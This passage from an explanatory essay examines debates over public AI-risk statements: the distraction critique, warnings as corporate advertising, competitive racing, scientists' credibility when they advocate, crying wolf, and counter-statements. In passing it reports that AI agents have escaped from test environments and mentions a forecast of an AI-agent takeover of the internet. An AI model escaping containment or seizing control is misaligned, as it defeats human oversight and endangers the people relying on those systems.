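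The experiments also leave out the competition for limited space and time that the distraction argument depends on. A person can give every danger on a list a high rating, but newspapers have limited front-page space and ministers have limited time. If an editor drops a story about wrongful arrests to make room for one about extinction, readers never see the first story, and asking them to rate dangers after reading the second won't show what they missed. Having participants read five headlines in one sitting is also a poor test of the effects of months of news.

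The little evidence about research funds is mostly reassuring, because funding for two of the critics' organizations did not collapse after the extinction statement. In August 2023, three months after the statement, the Ford Foundation gave Timnit Gebru's research institute $1.1 million over two years, up from $1 million over three years in 2021. It also gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from $570,000 over five years in 2021. But foundations take months to decide on grants, so Ford may have decided before the statement, and nobody knows how much it would have given without the statement.

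Governments have been less consistent. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous models. But at the Bletchley summit a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with catastrophic dangers and only one with issues such as democracy and fairness. That fits the critics' argument, though the British organisers said other international bodies were already working on present harms. The House of Lords later warned policymakers not to let exaggerated fears of existential risk distract them from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Its committee did not rule out a catastrophe, so at least some legislators can consider both kinds of risk.

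### Warnings as advertising

Because company leaders may gain investors and protection from smaller competitors by signing a warning, critics see some warnings as advertising.

A writer in The Wire Science asked "why Dr Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", and suggested that drawing attention to a hypothetical threat costs companies far less than dealing with the harm they already do. Kapoor and Narayanan used the word "criti-hype" for criticism that exaggerates what a product can do, and expected fear of AI to give companies an excuse to keep their models secret. On the day of the extinction statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that the greatest risks have historically come from the people who control a technology. On that view, rules that leave a few companies in charge could increase the risks.

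The executives' conduct gives critics good reason to be suspicious. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed the extinction statement, and their companies have kept releasing more powerful models since. Elon Musk's case is more awkward because the incorporation papers for his company xAI date from 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the date on the Pause letter. He announced the company that July, within the six months he had asked others to wait. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* extends the suspicion about Musk to other signatories, because many of them worked for OpenAI's competitors.

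Self-interest cannot explain most of the signatures, even though companies may benefit from the warnings. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and many other signatories are academics with nothing to sell.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which would have spared small competitors. Their opposition counts against the theory that companies want expensive rules, at least for those three. But it is also what one would expect from companies that liked the publicity of a warning and did not want to bear the cost of regulation.

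A claim that serves as advertising for a company can still be true. The company's interest is a reason to look for other evidence, and there is now plenty of other evidence of what AI systems can do. In 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan reasonably complained that the Pause letter relied on OpenAI's word for its claim that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". That complaint is much weaker now that AI has solved famous problems in mathematics and agents have escaped from test environments.

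### Signing a warning and building anyway

Pause letter signatories who sympathised with the companies blamed competition rather than dishonesty. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, told Struckman and Kupiec that the companies were "not actively interested in destroying the world", but he doubted they would pause, because none trusted the others to do the same.

An invented example shows how an executive could sincerely call for a slowdown and still keep building. Two companies each score an outcome at 3 if both slow down, 2 if both race, 4 if they race while the other slows down, and 0 if they slow down alone. Whatever the other does, each company scores higher by racing, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer 3. The head of either company could honestly call for a rule requiring both to slow down, and keep building until there is one.

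This explanation is convenient for executives because it can excuse nearly anything. It is also better at explaining why a company doesn't stop than why its founders joined the race. Musk had already expressed worry about AI publicly when he started xAI. Founders usually answer that careful people should be among the leaders. That may be true, but any founder can make the same argument.

An executive's concern is more believable if the company makes a sacrifice without waiting for its competitors, or supports a binding rule when legislators propose one. Anthropic's promise in September 2026 to admit outside evaluators, whatever other companies did, was a modest example.

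Two days after that promise, the digital rights group Fight for the Future, which campaigns against the use of AI in surveillance and war, responded to the executives' calls for a slowdown with *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). In it, the group's director, Evan Greer, said people could not trust "anything these self-interested billionaires say", but should take the danger of their technology seriously. She wanted Congress to listen to independent experts and the communities most affected, and to write strict rules that don't undermine open-source models or entrench the largest companies.

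Her position makes sense if the evidence for the warning comes from elsewhere, such as the incidents of that summer and researchers who have no stake in the companies. Otherwise it sounds contradictory, since a warning from somebody untrustworthy is poor evidence. Her position also lets a legislator accept the warning and reject the remedy that the companies prefer.

### Trust in scientists who campaign

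People trust scientists partly because they seem impartial. A scientist who signs a political demand may seem less impartial, and could damage the reputation of colleagues who didn't sign. Many scientists avoid public campaigns for this reason.

John Kotcher and colleagues (2017) tested whether scientists lose credibility by advocating, in an experiment with 1,235 Americans. Jacobs describes it in *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*. Participants read about a fictional Dr Dave Wilson, who was either a climate scientist or a television station's chief meteorologist, and then read one of six Facebook posts by him. In the mildest, Wilson reported that carbon dioxide in the air had passed 400 parts per million. In three others, he described the risks, compared two policies or urged people to act. In the last two, he backed a specific policy, either limiting emissions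 from power plants or building more nuclear plants.

Only the call for nuclear plants reduced Wilson's credibility, and only slightly, according to Eos. Just over half of Americans opposed such plants at the time, so people probably disliked the policy itself rather than his advocating one. The experiment could easily have missed a small loss of credibility, though, because only about 200 people read each post. The researchers also did not test rallies, newspaper articles or statements by whole institutions.

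Later experiments suggest that the loss of credibility depends on the subject. In *Correction*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2019) reported corrected results from a survey experiment on four topics. A scientist who backed a controversial measure against flu was rated 0.38 points less credible than one who only gave information, while one who backed an uncontroversial flu measure was rated 0.22 points more credible. On climate change, a controversial proposal made practically no difference.

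*Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary activism hurt scientists' reputations slightly and breaking the law hurt them more. In the first experiment, 491 Americans read about one scientist who attended rallies and wrote to politicians and another who gave public lectures. They rated the activist slightly less competent (5.44 out of 7, compared with 5.65) but agreed with both about equally. In the second, with 636 people, the activist had been arrested while trying to block a railway. People rated the credibility of that scientist's findings 6.7 out of 10, compared with 8.2 for a scientist who only taught and did research. They also trusted the activist's whole field a little less.

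Signing a statement is much more like writing to a politician than blocking a railway, so the first experiment is a better guide to what AI scientists risk. It may still exaggerate the loss of credibility, because each participant saw the two scientists one after the other and could compare them. Readers of a public statement seldom have a neutral scientist to compare with the signatories.

The largest loss of trust came after the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in October 2020. In the summer of 2021, Zhang surveyed 4,260 Americans for *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023). Half read a summary of the endorsement, and the other half read about *Nature*'s new visual design. Among Trump supporters, those who read about the endorsement rated *Nature* 0.85 standard deviations lower on being well informed and 0.63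 lower on being unbiased, which are very large effects for a short message.

The endorsement also made Trump supporters less likely to seek information from *Nature*. When offered articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants of the virus, 37 per cent of Trump supporters in the control group asked for *Nature*'s, compared with about 23 per cent of those who had read about the endorsement. Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general fell too, though by only 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose, and there was little sign that either group changed its mind about the candidates. Zhang did not check whether the effects lasted.

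Zhang reconciles this result with Kotcher's by pointing out that telling people how to vote is a stronger form of advocacy than backing a policy. Most AI statements are of the safer kind, since their signatories ask for policies and several organisers recruit from both parties. The company employees who endorsed Bernie Sanders's bill by name took a greater risk, because they tied their warning to a prominent left-wing senator. If the parties move further apart on AI, even a neutral warning may start to look partisan. Republicans are already wary of scientists' advocacy. In a survey that Thürmer and colleagues cite, 35 per cent of them wanted scientists to take an active role in policy debates, compared with 67 per cent of Democrats.

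### Crying wolf

Organisers have published repeated warnings since 2023, usually without saying when the danger will arrive. Sceptics can't prove these warnings wrong, but they can point out each year that nothing has happened, and the public may eventually stop listening. Nobody seems to have tested whether AI warnings are having this effect. Environmental scientists have the same worry. *What is the role of scientists in meeting the environmental challenges* describes the danger of "crying wolf" through exaggerated claims about lost species, but adds that scientists may lose just as much credibility by keeping quiet about an extreme threat.

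Years without a catastrophe are weaker evidence against a warning than they seem. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that AI carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe every year or no chance at all. If the 1 per cent figure is right, a decade still has about a 90 per cent chance of passing without a catastrophe, so after one such decade the reader should lower their probability for that figure only from 50 to about 47 per cent. If the warning were of a 10 per cent chance every year, the probability would fall to about 26 per cent. People who make stronger claims therefore stand to lose more credibility if no catastrophe occurs.

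The extinction statement includes no date or probability, which protects its signatories from a failed prediction but also prevents anyone from checking their judgment. Amodei risked a failed prediction in September 2026, when he put a date on a possible takeover of the internet by AI agents. Critics will quote him if September 2027 passes without one, although he said only that it might happen.

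Companies could also prevent such a takeover because they took his warning seriously, and the warning would then look much like a false alarm. Programmers spent years fixing the millennium bug, and when little went wrong on 1 January 2000, many people concluded it had never been a serious problem.

### Rival statements

Experts who disagree with a public statement can publish one of their own. In July 2023, seven weeks after the extinction statement, the British Computer Society, a professional body for computing, released a letter describing AI as a force for good, not a threat to humanity. More than 1,300 people signed it. Improve the News' *Open Letter* summarised the case for optimism as a call to focus on tangible harms and benefits instead of apocalyptic predictions. The society has about 70,000 members, so even if every signatory was a member, fewer than 2 per cent signed. The signatures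 show that many computing professionals rejected the warning, but they don't establish what most of the profession thought.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published a statement on 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit. Its signatories argued that openness and wide access make AI safer, and called them "a global priority", the phrase from the extinction statement. They accepted that open models carry risks but opposed the idea that only tight control by a few companies could protect the public. Some of them had commercial interests too. Yann LeCun worked for Meta, which gave its models away, and the head of Mistral, another maker of open models, also signed.

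In November 2025, dozens of academics asked Ursula von der Leyen to withdraw her prediction that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026. They attributed the prediction to company marketing, but it has held up better than their objection. No large group seems to have signed a counter-statement to the Superintelligence Statement or the Pacing letter, though individual critics such as Dean Ball objected to the Superintelligence Statement.

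If people see lists of names on both sides, they may conclude that experts are evenly split. Nobody appears to have tested this with AI statements, but Sander van der Linden and colleagues (2017) ran a very similar test with the Oregon Petition. Americans who read that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree about global warming raised their estimate of scientific agreement by about 20 points. Those who saw only the petition lowered theirs by about 9. People who saw both hardly changed their estimate, so the misleading list of names cancelled the effect of the accurate information. Warning people in advance that the petition was misleading preserved between a third and two-thirds of the accurate information's effect.

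AI experts do disagree, however, so rival lists mislead people less about AI than about the climate. People can correctly conclude from the lists that researchers are divided over extinction, but not that half of them see nothing to worry about. Most respondents in Field's small survey thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

### More than two camps

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, object to the common picture of two hostile camps, one concerned about bias and exploitation and the other about extinction. They point out that people in both supposed camps want stronger regulation and distrust AI companies. Many disagreements also do not fit this division, such as whether open models are dangerous, whether anyone can measure intelligence, and how much control people have over the course of technology.

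Bristow and colleagues fear that people who worry about extinction and people who worry about bias could become two opposed camps. If the two groups also disagreed on every other question, each would find it easier to caricature the other, and there would be fewer "surprising validators", people who can win over opponents because nobody expected them to agree. Bristow and colleagues cite climate change and Covid-19 as problems on which such divisions weakened the collective response.

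Field's survey partly supports the two-camp picture. Respondents fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an agent people might not be able to control. Bristow and colleagues accept that this is one of the deepest disagreements and that it affects many others, including how urgent the problem is and how to divide resources. But people can split into two groups on this question without splitting that way on everything else.

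Some people have signed statements from supposedly opposite camps. Bruce Schneier signed both the extinction statement and Mozilla's. Maria Ressa signed Mozilla's two years before she announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines.
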